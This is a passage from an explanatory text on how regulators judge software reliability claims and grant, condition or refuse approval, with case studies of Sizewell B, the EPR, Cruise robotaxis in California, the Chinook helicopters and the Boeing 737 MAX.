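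An invented example shows why the secondary system did not need to cover every fault. Suppose the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands, the secondary fails once in 10,000, and they fail independently. A fault that happens once a year would cause an accident once in 1,000 years with the primary system alone, and once in 10 million years with both. A fault that happens once in 10,000 years would cause an accident once in 10 million years even with the primary system alone.

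#### The inspectorate's demand

In November 1990, a minister told Parliament that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not allow fuel into the reactor until it had approved a safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard 1990). The inspectorate did not promise to accept the software. At the time, the operator, Nuclear Electric, planned to load fuel in December 1993.

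In October 1991 another minister said, according to Hansard, that the inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable case. The inspectorate wanted a robust demonstration of excellence in production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype to the finished product. ONR's test today is recognisably the same. The inspectorate also published its requirements, so outsiders could see what Nuclear Electric had to show.

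Some outsiders were not reassured. By January 1993 the government had received six letters from members of Parliament and about 300 printed postcards on the subject. One member asked for an independent investigation of the software. The minister replied that the inspectorate would ensure the software was fully validated as part of its own independent assessment (Hansard, 1993). The British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, sent an open letter with suggestions. In March the minister reported that the inspectorate thought it was already addressing every safety issue the letter raised, and that Nuclear Electric saw no need to change the system (Hansard, 1993).

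#### Analysis and testing

The American company Westinghouse supplied the software, and Nuclear Electric arranged for others to examine it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one part of this examination. As at Darlington, the analysts examined the code after it was written. They used MALPAS, a set of tools that builds a mathematical description of a program for analysts to compare with the specification.

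Littlewood and colleagues explain two limits of such tools. The tools accept only part of an ordinary programming language, so engineers may have to translate the program first, which takes time and can introduce errors. They also handle only programs that do one thing at a time. Nuclear Electric's engineers did deal with one gap left by the Darlington inspection. Ward cites a 1992 paper by two of them, Pavey and Winsborrow, on how to show that the contents of the memory chips match the programmer's text. Such a check would expose a fault in the compiler.

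The engineers also ran a large number of dynamic tests, feeding the system simulated plant signals and comparing its response with a prediction. Press reports in 1993 said that the software had failed many of them. Nuclear Electric attributed most of the mismatches to the test equipment. A mismatch can come from an error in the software or in the test itself, so engineers had to trace each one to its cause before they could tell whether the software was at fault.

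#### The figure the inspectorate accepted

The evidence supported a pfd of only 10⁻³ for the primary system, not the original 10⁻⁴, so the safety case relied more on the secondary system. According to ONR, the plant needed an overall pfd of 10⁻⁷, typically made up of 10⁻³ from the primary system and 10⁻⁴ from the secondary. Littlewood and colleagues give the same two figures and add that the 10⁻³ covers only failures to shut the reactor down and keep it safe afterwards. Needless shutdowns had a separate limit.

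The system without software therefore has the more demanding of the two figures. This was a sensible solution, because Nuclear Electric claimed less reliability for the software instead of stretching the evidence. But Littlewood and colleagues called recent British experience very expensive for each safety function, given the modest reliability accepted.

### Why programs fail together

Multiplying the two failure probabilities (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷) is valid only if the systems fail independently. Independence is believable for a computer and a simple electrical system that share very little. It would help designers greatly if two programs also failed independently, because two teams could then each write a version with a failure probability of 10⁻³ and claim 10⁻⁶ for the pair.

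John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random tests and compared the answers with those of another program they had checked with particular care.

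Most of the versions were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed about 700 times in the million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same test about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent at the 99% confidence level.

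Their counts also show that in a protection system with two of these versions, chosen at random, both would have failed together about 13 times in a million tests. This is less than a fiftieth of the average single version's failure rate, but about 36 times the rate expected if failures were independent. Students wrote the programs, so these ratios may not hold in industry. But Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, report that other controlled experiments also contradict independence. They still think diversity is a good way to build reliable systems, and cite aircraft controls and railway signalling that have worked very well. However, it is hard to know how much diversity has improved a particular pair's reliability.

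#### Two systems of 0.001

Programs written by separate teams can fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1% of demands involve an awkward combination of readings, and that each team has a one-in-ten chance of getting any such demand wrong. Both teams handle all other demands correctly.

| Kind of demand | Share of demands | Chance that A fails | Chance that B fails | Chance that both fail |
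|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Awkward | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All demands | 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Programs A and B each have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001, but the pair has a pfd of 0.0001, which is 100 times higher than multiplying their pfds would give. If A has failed, the demand must have been a difficult one, so B's chance of failing on it is 0.1 rather than 0.001.

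Eckhardt and Lee derived the general rule in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular demand. Then, averaged over all demands,

probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is 0.000099. The variance measures how much the demands differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if all demands are equally difficult.

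Two systems can fail together less often if they tend to fail on different demands. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that, when the teams use different methods, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. If B correctly handled every demand on which A might fail, the two would never fail together. For this reason the task force requires functional diversity whenever possible. One system might detect an accident from the temperature and the other from the pressure, so that they receive different inputs. But if both run on the same operating system, or use the same model of sensor with a small program inside it, a single fault can still disable both.

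If two systems each have a pfd of 0.001, the pair's true pfd can therefore lie anywhere between zero and 0.001. Testing the pair directly would resolve this uncertainty, but supporting a claim of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million realistic demands without a joint failure, as many as for a single system.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's 2012 paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, shows how to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. Channel A is an ordinary, complicated program with some probability of failure on demand (pfd). Channel B performs only the essential safety function, and is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it contains no fault capable of making it fail. For B, the assessor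 estimates only the probability that it is not perfect, rather than how often it fails.

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

probability that both fail ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B is already either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives. A difficult demand makes an imperfect B more likely to fail, but it doesn't change the chance that B is imperfect. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

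The weak point is that nobody knows the two numbers exactly, and an assessor who is wrong about one may also be wrong about the other. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that both teams understood the requirements. If they did, A's pfd is 0.0001 and B has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect. If they misunderstood, A's pfd is 0.01 and B has a 50% chance of being imperfect. The weighted averages are about 0.0011 for A and 5% for B, and their product is about 0.00006. The correct calculation multiplies the two numbers within each case and then takes the weighted average of the results, which gives 0.0005, about nine times higher.

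Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the assessor set aside a probability, C, that a shared mistake defeats both channels. The bound is then roughly C plus the product of the two remaining figures. If C is 10⁻⁴, improving either channel cannot bring the bound below 10⁻⁴. The hard question is then how likely the two channels are to share a mistake, most obviously in the requirements. Experts have a better chance of answering this than the question it replaces.

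Burns and Littlewood apply the idea to programs that have to finish each calculation by a deadline. Channel A runs all the calculations, and engineers measure how long it takes. Channel B runs only the critical calculations on a simpler design, and engineers calculate its longest possible running time from the code. They argue that measurement and calculation can go wrong in such different ways that the assessor's doubts about the two channels are independent. However, they assume that the deadlines are right, and a deadline too long to keep an aircraft stable would defeat both channels.

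### What regulators require of a back-up

The task force also bars applicants from claiming a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for four programs with a pfd of 10⁻¹ each, because the programs may fail on the same demands. If all four fail on the same 2% of demands, the combination fails at least 200 times as often as the applicant claims. Tests that show only that each program handles nine demands in ten would not reveal this. Applicants also may not use diversity to make up for missing evidence that each program meets its own specification.

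ONR applies a similar rule to the minor computer systems that reduce how often a plant needs its main protection. By giving each system a little credit, an applicant could arrive at a very low demand frequency. ONR therefore expects their combined credit in any one accident sequence to be no better than about 10⁻¹. If the applicant wants more credit than that, inspectors should consider treating each system as a full safety system and applying both legs of the two-part test.

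For the most important functions, ONR expects one of the diverse systems to use no computer. This expectation caused difficulty for the EPR reactor's control systems. ONR says that, despite much research, nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to show that two complex computer systems will not fail on the same demand. Two computer-based systems may be acceptable as a special case, but the licensee then has to review all the relevant science and precedents, obtain an independent assessment of everything that could make both systems fail, and put each system through the two-part test.

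Designers from other countries have not always worked to the British limits. When ONR assessed Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, it noted that the risk analysis put the probability of software common-cause failure in the protection system at about 10⁻⁵ per demand, a tenth of the lowest figure the British limit allows for one computer-based system. ONR asked Westinghouse to work out whether the plant would still be safe enough if the probability were higher.

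American policy starts from the consequences of a shared failure instead of a numerical limit. Under a policy the NRC's commissioners adopted in 1993, an applicant must assume that a shared software fault occurs and check whether it could disable a safety function. If it could, the plant needs a diverse means of performing that function, or a different function that gives adequate protection. The back-up may itself use computers. In 2022 the NRC's staff told other regulators that the policy had worked well for licensing, but they proposed widening it to let applicants match their effort to the risk for the most important systems, as they already could for less important ones.

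The commissioners approved the wider policy in May 2023, and the staff revised their guidance for reviewers in 2024. Applicants still have to analyse common-cause failure. They can follow the older approach, but they may now instead use a risk assessment to justify other measures, and in some cases to leave out an automatic diverse back-up. The new option is sound where the assessment shows that the plant could tolerate a complete software failure, for instance because operators would have hours to act. It is much weaker where the result depends on the software being very unlikely to fail, because applicants have no good way of measuring that probability.

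## Conditional approval

Regulators often have to decide before all the evidence exists. Engineers may not finish a reactor's protection software until the plant is half built, and nobody can see how other drivers react to a driverless car until it is on the road. The regulator can refuse until the evidence arrives, or it can give a conditional approval, which holds only within stated limits, for a stated time, or while the holder meets stated duties. Conditional approval is reasonable if the conditions keep the danger small until the evidence arrives, and if the regulator can still say no at that point.

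### What each condition does

There are five main kinds of condition. Regulators often use several at once, because each deals with a different uncertainty.

| Condition | Example | Uncertainty it reduces | Uncertainty it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on where and how the system operates | A driverless taxi may run only at night and at low speed | Whether the system will meet situations it cannot handle | How well it handles the permitted situations |
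| Staged increase in exposure | Darlington ran at 1% of full power before its full licence | How the system behaves in real use | Rare failures, and problems that appear only at full scale |
| Time limit | Darlington's licence lasted a set number of years | Whether an old decision still fits the facts | Whether the system is safe until the limit expires |
| Duty to supply evidence or redesign | Ontario Hydro had to redesign Darlington's shutdown software | Whatever the new evidence or design settles | Everything it would settle, until it arrives |
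| Duty to monitor and report | Operators of driverless cars report collisions | How often visible failures happen | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

Operating limits can eliminate a danger. If a car never drives itself in fog, it doesn't matter how badly it handles fog. But somebody has to enforce the limit, and the designers have to know which situations are dangerous. Britain's restricted release of the Chinook, a military helicopter, relied on such limits, and AI companies do something similar when they give only selected customers access to a model.

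Staging limits how much harm a fault can do before someone corrects it, though it does not make the system itself safer. Suppose a fault in a driverless car causes a serious crash once every 100,000 miles, each car drives 100 miles a day, and engineers need two weeks after the first crash to find the fault. If ten cars keep driving during those two weeks, they cover 14,000 miles, and the chance of another crash is about 13%. A thousand cars would cover 1.4 million miles and have about 14 more crashes. Staging therefore works only if somebody notices the first crash and can stop the fleet from growing.

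Requiring an approval holder to supply evidence later does not reduce the risk in the meantime, so regulators usually combine this requirement with other conditions. They can also agree in advance which changes the holder may make after approval, as some regulators do for medical device software.

### The EPR's control systems

The EPR is a large pressurised-water reactor designed by the French company AREVA. In 2009 one was under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland and another at Flamanville in France, and the French utility EDF planned to build more in Britain. The design relied on two computer systems. Teleperm XS, made for nuclear use, ran the main protection system. SPPA-T2000, an ordinary industrial system, ran the normal controls and some of the back-up protection.

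According to Nuclear Engineering International, Finland's regulator was the first to question this arrangement, in December 2008. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose nuclear division later became ONR, objected in a 2009 letter to the two companies, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*. HSE thought the design was too complicated and the two systems too closely connected. British practice normally lets a protection system send information to less important systems but not receive commands from them, and the EPR broke this rule.

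HSE also doubted the companies' reliability claims. They claimed a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for the main protection system, beyond the usual claim limit of 10⁻⁴, and 10⁻⁴ for SPPA-T2000, which as far as HSE knew had not been developed to the nuclear standards for protection systems. Together the claims came to 10⁻⁹, a hundred times better than the 10⁻⁷ claimed at Sizewell B, which has a back-up without software. With more believable figures, the plant's estimated risk would have approached or exceeded HSE's limits for new plants. More evidence about the software would therefore not have been enough, and HSE suggested a hardware back-up like the one at Olkiluoto.

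In November 2009 the three regulators made their concerns public in the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, published by ASN, then the French nuclear regulator. Their main point was that a safety system meant to protect against a control system's failure should not fail along with it. The companies had agreed to change the design, and the regulators thought the solutions in the three countries would probably be similar, though not necessarily identical.

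#### The British and French solutions

For Britain, the companies added a third system, built from simple electronics, that can protect the reactor if both computer systems fail. They also cut their claims for the computers, as ONR recorded in its detailed assessment:

| | Original claim (pfd) | Revised claim (pfd) |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system (Teleperm XS) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
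| Back-up without computers | None | 10⁻³ |
| All systems fail, if they fail independently | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| All systems fail, if SPPA-T2000 always fails when the main system does | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

If the systems fail independently, the combined figure is the same as before. The new design helps if the two computer systems fail together, as programs often do. In the worst case, it is a hundred times better than the old one, even though the companies claim less for each computer.

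This assumes that the back-up shares nothing important with the computers. ONR found that one set of equipment prepared sensor signals for all three systems, and that some of its modules contained software. A fault in that equipment might disable every line of protection, so ONR asked for separate evidence about any component that more than one system used.

In France, according to ASN (2012), EDF copied some of SPPA-T2000's protection functions onto Teleperm XS so that the plant could cope if SPPA-T2000 failed during certain accidents. ASN then lifted its reservations, but it still had to examine the detailed design before the reactor could start. The French change protects against the loss of SPPA-T2000, while the British one also covers the loss of both computer systems. ASN gave no reliability figure when it announced its decision, so the two changes cannot be compared numerically.

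#### Interim acceptance

ONR was assessing the EPR through its Generic Design Assessment, which reviews a reactor design before ONR decides whether to allow construction at a particular site. In December 2011 it gave the design an interim acceptance with 31 open issues, six of them about the control systems. ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012) defines open issues of this kind as significant but resolvable. ONR would not allow safety-related construction of the reactor and its main safety buildings until the companies had resolved all 31.

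For each issue, the companies published a plan listing the documents they would deliver and when. ONR's specialists assessed the results, and a separate panel had to agree before ONR closed the issue. One issue arose because the companies' documents described an obsolete version of SPPA-T2000, although any British plant would use its successor. The companies had to show that the change did not affect safety.

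The panel cleared the last issue on 7 December 2012, and ONR issued its final acceptance that month. The acceptance lasts ten years and commits ONR not to reopen settled questions unless something significant changes. It does not allow anyone to build a reactor, which requires a site licence and a further permission under that licence.

#### How the software issue was closed

One of the six issues concerned the second half of ONR's test, in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software. The companies had relied almost entirely on the quality of their own work and had no plan for these checks. They also questioned whether the methods for them were mature enough, so ONR asked for pilot studies.

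The pilots went well enough for the companies to agree to a full programme. Analysts will compare the program with a mathematical specification, using the same MALPAS tools as at Sizewell B. They will also translate the installed code back into the original programming language to look for errors the compiler introduced. Testers will run the 50,000 tests planned for Hinkley Point C, the first British EPR station.

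The protection system has four divisions, each set up slightly differently. According to ONR, one division gets 46,500 statistical tests, the other three get 500 each, and the remaining 2,000 tests target functions that only some of the divisions perform.

ONR closed the issue because the companies had a credible programme, although nobody had yet carried it out. It then required the future operator to complete the programme before raising the reactor's power. ONR could hardly have asked for results in 2012, because the final software for a British plant did not exist. But the planned 46,500 tests are only just above the 46,050 failure-free tests that a claim of 10⁻⁴ needs at 99% confidence. If a single test fails, engineers may have to fix the software and restart the count after the reactor has been built.

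### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses limits, stages and reporting duties together to license self-driving cars. The manufacturer must state the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which it designed the automated driving system. For example, the first permit for commercial service the DMV gave Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, covered parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour. Before applying for such a permit, a manufacturer must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one.

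#### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and moved another 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the DMV's letter to Cruise, quoted in The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*.

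Cruise met officials the next day. The California DMV states in its suspension order that the company did not disclose the second movement, which increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no set end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV's stated grounds included that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety (IoT World Today, *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*). Within days, Cruise had stopped all its driverless operations (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023).

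Engineers could correct the car's behaviour, but the misreporting was harder to fix. The DMV relied on Cruise for most of what it knew about the fleet, so if it could not trust the company's reports, it could not tell whether the other conditions were working.

The DMV had already tried a milder measure, asking Cruise to halve its fleet after an earlier collision with a fire engine, according to InsideEVs. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023) states that the city had also wanted the state's utilities commission, which separately regulates robotaxi services, to let them expand only in steps and only after they met safety requirements.

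#### The rules in 2026

On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that keep the three stages and set a minimum mileage for each phase of testing. The minimum is 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Until then, the state did not allow automated trucks above 10,000 pounds at all (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

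Manufacturers also have stricter duties to provide a safety case and report data, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxis have not changed. Local officials can now mark an emergency area electronically, and driverless cars must leave it at once and stay out. A company that ignores this rule may lose its permits, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*.

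The mileage thresholds are too low to show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. A company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. Driving 50,000 miles without a serious crash shows only that such crashes happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles. This is enough to expose gross faults before the safety driver gets out, but any further step needs other evidence.

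### When learning in service is justified

The argument for approving a system before the evidence is complete has three premises: the missing evidence can come only from use, the conditions of approval keep exposure small, and people will notice any harm in time to stop it. These premises fit driverless cars better than reactors, but not completely.

Some evidence can only be gathered by putting a system into use. No simulator can show for certain how pedestrians will behave around a driverless taxi, or which situations its designers overlooked. But many of the EPR's open issues concerned work that the companies could do on paper or on a test rig. Convenience may justify postponing such work, but the delay is not necessary.

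Operating the software may also produce very little evidence. If a plant needs its shutdown system once a year, it would take about 3,000 years of real demands to support a pfd of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Evidence about cars accumulates much faster because a fleet drives all day. But manufacturers update the software often, and strictly speaking each new version needs its own record.

Exposure is easiest to limit when many small units do the work. A regulator can cap the number of taxis, and one crash usually harms only a few people. But all the cars run the same program, so a faulty update can affect the whole fleet at once. Limits on exposure give weaker protection at a reactor, where one accident could harm a whole region. Running at 1% power helps because the core produces much less heat, but the plant has to reach full power eventually. People may also be exposed to a trial they never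 agreed to join, as the pedestrian in San Francisco was.

Detection can fail even when the harm is obvious. In the Cruise case, everyone knew the taxi had hit someone, but the regulator did not at first know what the car had done next. A duty to report is much stronger if the regulator can check reports against police records, video or data that the company does not control. Failures are even harder to detect in a shutdown system, which can stop working without anyone noticing until the plant needs it.

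Stopping the system also does not undo the harm. The DMV could take Cruise's cars off the road in a day, but the pedestrian had already been injured. Learning about a system's safety while it is in service is therefore easiest to defend when minor failures give warning of serious ones, because monitoring comes too late if the first visible failure is likely to be a catastrophe.

### When conditions become permanent

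The main objection to conditional approval is that a regulator may struggle to enforce the conditions later. By the time the missing evidence is due, the operator has spent most of the money and customers may depend on the system. Refusing approval then costs far more than refusing it at the start, as the interest on Darlington's idle plant showed, so the regulator will be tempted to extend the deadline or accept weaker evidence.

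The deadlines in a conditional approval can change. In a reply that Lowry (2021) published on his blog, ONR explained that it ties the duties left over from the EPR assessment to events in the construction project instead of calendar dates. It had revised some of these milestones because the originals were estimates it made before the project began. Tying a duty to an event is sensible, since the operator cannot load fuel or raise power until it has done the work. But if the regulator moves the duty to a later event, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it had a good engineering reason or was responding to pressure.

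One defence is to settle the hard questions before anyone spends money on construction. ONR put about £32 million of work into assessing the EPR, at the companies' expense, before construction of any British EPR began. EDF and AREVA wanted to leave the justification of "smart" devices, such as sensors with small programs inside them, until the detailed design of a particular plant. ONR refused because it had found this work long and complicated, and thought postponing it would risk late and expensive delays. It made the companies try their method on two devices first.

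A regulator can also choose conditions that the licence holder will want lifted. Ontario Hydro's licence barred it from changing Darlington's shutdown software, which gave the company its own reason to complete the redesign. A time limit has a similar effect, because the holder must make its case again or lose its permission.

The power to suspend a permit also helps, provided that the regulator can use it without causing too much harm. General Motors had spent billions of dollars on Cruise when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The DMV's decision was easier than a nuclear regulator's would be, because San Francisco could manage without the taxis, while shutting down a large power station may leave a country short of electricity.

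The best protection is a design that would still be acceptable if the evidence turned out worse than expected. The back-up at Sizewell B made a weaker claim for the software acceptable, and the EPR's back-up could do the same. If the tests at Hinkley Point C supported only 10⁻³ for the main protection system, and the other computer system always failed with it, the back-up would still bring the combined figure to 10⁻⁶. ONR would have to judge whether that was enough, but it would not have to choose between accepting an unsupported claim and leaving a finished reactor idle.

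## Refusal and withdrawal

If no set of conditions can make up for the missing evidence, the regulator has to refuse the application. A refusal means that the applicant has not shown the system to be safe enough, which does not imply that the system is dangerous. For example, a developer might claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ but have run only 460 failure-free tests, which support a pfd of 10⁻² at 99% confidence. The regulator should reject the claim, even though the program may be perfect.

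Applicants often respond to a refusal by saying that nobody has found a dangerous fault. This argument fails if the applicant has to prove safety, but it usually succeeds if the regulator has to prove danger, because a fault that affects one demand in 10,000 can take thousands of tests to find.

### Forms of refusal

An outright refusal ends the application, so the applicant must start again or give up. Regulators seldom need to go that far, because an applicant who sees a refusal coming usually changes the design, as the EPR's designers did. More often, the regulator withholds consent to the next step until better evidence arrives. Britain's nuclear inspectorate took this position over fuel loading at Sizewell B. The application stays open, but the operator pays for the delay.

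Some organisations separate the experts who judge the evidence from the officials who decide whether to approve a system. The officials can approve one that the experts refuse to recommend, but the refusal puts the objection on record and may lead to stricter limits.

Withdrawal cancels a permission that the regulator has given, as California did with Cruise's permits. An approved system stays in use until the regulator acts, whereas a delay before approval would have kept it out of use. The burden of proof also tends to shift to the regulator, which now has to justify disrupting a business and its customers.

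A developer may hold back its own product, as AI companies have done with some models, but a regulator's refusal binds the applicant whether or not the applicant agrees.

### Chinook Mk2: an adviser overruled

In 1990, Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered a £143 million upgrade of 32 Chinook transport helicopters to a new standard, the Mk2. Each would get a computer system, FADEC, to control the flow of fuel to its two engines. The ministry treated the Mk2 as a new type of aircraft, so the upgraded helicopters needed a new airworthiness approval. *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes the dispute that followed.

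The ministry's test centre at Boscombe Down wanted to verify the software by static code analysis. The contractor, EDS-SCICON, sorted anomalies into four categories and expected well-developed software to contain very few, if any, of the most serious kind. After checking 18% of the code, it had found 21 anomalies in the most serious category and 154 in the next. It then stopped because the way the programmers had written the software made it impractical to verify all of it by this method.

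If the rest of the code was similar, the whole program contained about 117 anomalies of the most serious kind. But an anomaly is not necessarily a fault that could endanger a helicopter. In Hansard (1997), a defence minister gave a milder account, saying that the contractor had reviewed 17% of the code and made 485 observations. Most concerned errors in the documentation, and none was considered safety-critical. According to the National Audit Office, the system's design authority had reviewed the anomalies and concluded that none affected airworthiness. The minister named the design authority for FADEC as Textron Lycoming, which supplied the system, so this reassurance came from the supplier. More than 80% of the code had not been through the analysis.

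In October 1993, Boscombe Down told the ministry that it could not recommend release. It cited the "unquantifiable risk" of software that nobody could verify, and said a rewrite was essential. The ministry replied that static code analysis was Boscombe Down's own policy and that defence standards did not require it.

Boscombe Down also recommended limits in case the armed forces had to fly the helicopter before the software rewrite. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that the responsible official made these limits compulsory in an interim release on 9 November 1993. Crews had to test the engines' overspeed protection before flight, and land as soon as possible if either engine switched to its back-up control or behaved oddly. The helicopter could weigh no more than 18 tonnes, which was light enough to fly on one engine.

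The weight limit barely restricted the RAF, since 90% of its operations already fell within it. It was a sensible precaution against losing one engine, but both engines relied on the same software, so a fault could in principle affect both at once. The weight limit would not help in that case. The ministry did not grant a full release until September 1998, after the manufacturer had improved the software.

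#### The crash on the Mull of Kintyre

On 2 June 1994, a Chinook Mk2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The helicopter had flown only 57 hours since its upgrade and carried no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder. The RAF's board of inquiry could not establish a definite cause, but thought the crew had most likely chosen too slow a climb to clear the high ground.

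Two senior officers who reviewed the board's report found both pilots grossly negligent. RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". Philip and colleagues concluded that the officers had misapplied this standard, and the government cleared the pilots in 2011.

The ministry has argued that the engine software could not have been a factor. According to Hansard (2000), investigators found that both engines were running at high speed on impact, with no sign of an earlier failure. The chief engineering investigator found no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly in a radar altimeter. But he said he could not confirm that the helicopter had been working properly, because the impact and fire had destroyed so much evidence. Computer Weekly's *Chinook* quotes the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee,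 which thought it "very difficult to rule out categorically a technical fault". Liam Fox, the defence secretary who commissioned the 2011 review, has since told Channel 4 News (*Chinook crash*) that the ministry may have misled him and the reviewers.

The cause is still disputed, so the crash doesn't settle whether Boscombe Down was right to fear the software. Its advice was sound either way, because in October 1993 nobody could show how the software would behave. The Mk2's later service record is mixed. By November 1997, the RAF had filed 519 incident reports, 70 of them about the engine control system. The ministry traced 17 of these to software faults. In May 1998, the House of Commons Defence Committee still concluded that the fleet appeared reasonably safe and reliable.

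### Chinook Mk3: delivered without the evidence

In 1995 the ministry ordered 14 more Chinooks and decided that eight should be an enhanced version, the Mk3, for special forces. These eight were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998. The new displays would not fit into the existing cockpit, and the ministry could not afford a fully digital cockpit like the one in the Dutch air force's Chinooks. So the designers combined old analogue instruments with new digital ones, according to the National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004).

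The contract did not require anyone to analyse the cockpit software against British defence standards. The ministry had expected to base its safety case on the cockpit's similarity to the Dutch one, but no other helicopter had this mixture of instruments, so the argument failed. By December 2001, the contractor had delivered all eight helicopters, and they met the contract, but the ministry could not show that they were safe.

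Pilots could fly the Mk3 only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and when they could see enough outside to manage without the flight displays. This ruled out everything except limited trials. The Mk2 had also flown under restrictions, but it could still do most of its work.

One of the main contractors later offered access to some of the software data. The National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older software did not suit the techniques. Darlington's engineers had faced a similar problem.

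The ministry kept the helicopters in storage while it worked on a technical fix. In March 2007, it urgently needed more helicopters in Afghanistan, so it cancelled the fix and decided to convert the Mk3s to the simpler Mk2 standard. In 2008 the National Audit Office put the total cost at £422 million, or about £53 million per helicopter instead of the planned £32 million. It concluded that the conversion would have been unnecessary if the ministry had made faster progress with the fix. Some of the cost therefore came from slow decisions after the refusal.

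### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the certificate of an existing aircraft. The MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a set of preliminary findings by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Boeing had added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS was supposed to make the MAX feel like earlier 737s to pilots (Fortune, 2020). Airlines could then move their 737 pilots to the new model with little extra training.

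#### How Boeing classed MCAS

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and concluded that such a delay could be catastrophic.

American rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have required Boeing to ensure that one bad sensor could not set off MCAS. With the lower rating, MCAS could rely on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. That sensor gave false readings in both crashes.

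In preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, the committee staff also criticise Boeing for not classing MCAS as a safety-critical system. They say Boeing played down MCAS's status as a new system to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

#### What the FAA delegated and did not see

The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers to do some of the work. Selected employees, still paid by the manufacturer, examine designs and make findings on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft well, but their employer has an interest in the result. A House committee listed this conflict of interest among the main causes of the 737 MAX's problems, together with production pressure and Boeing's influence over the FAA, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Stephen Dickson,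 the FAA's head at the time, accepted that the system could improve but denied that it was broken.

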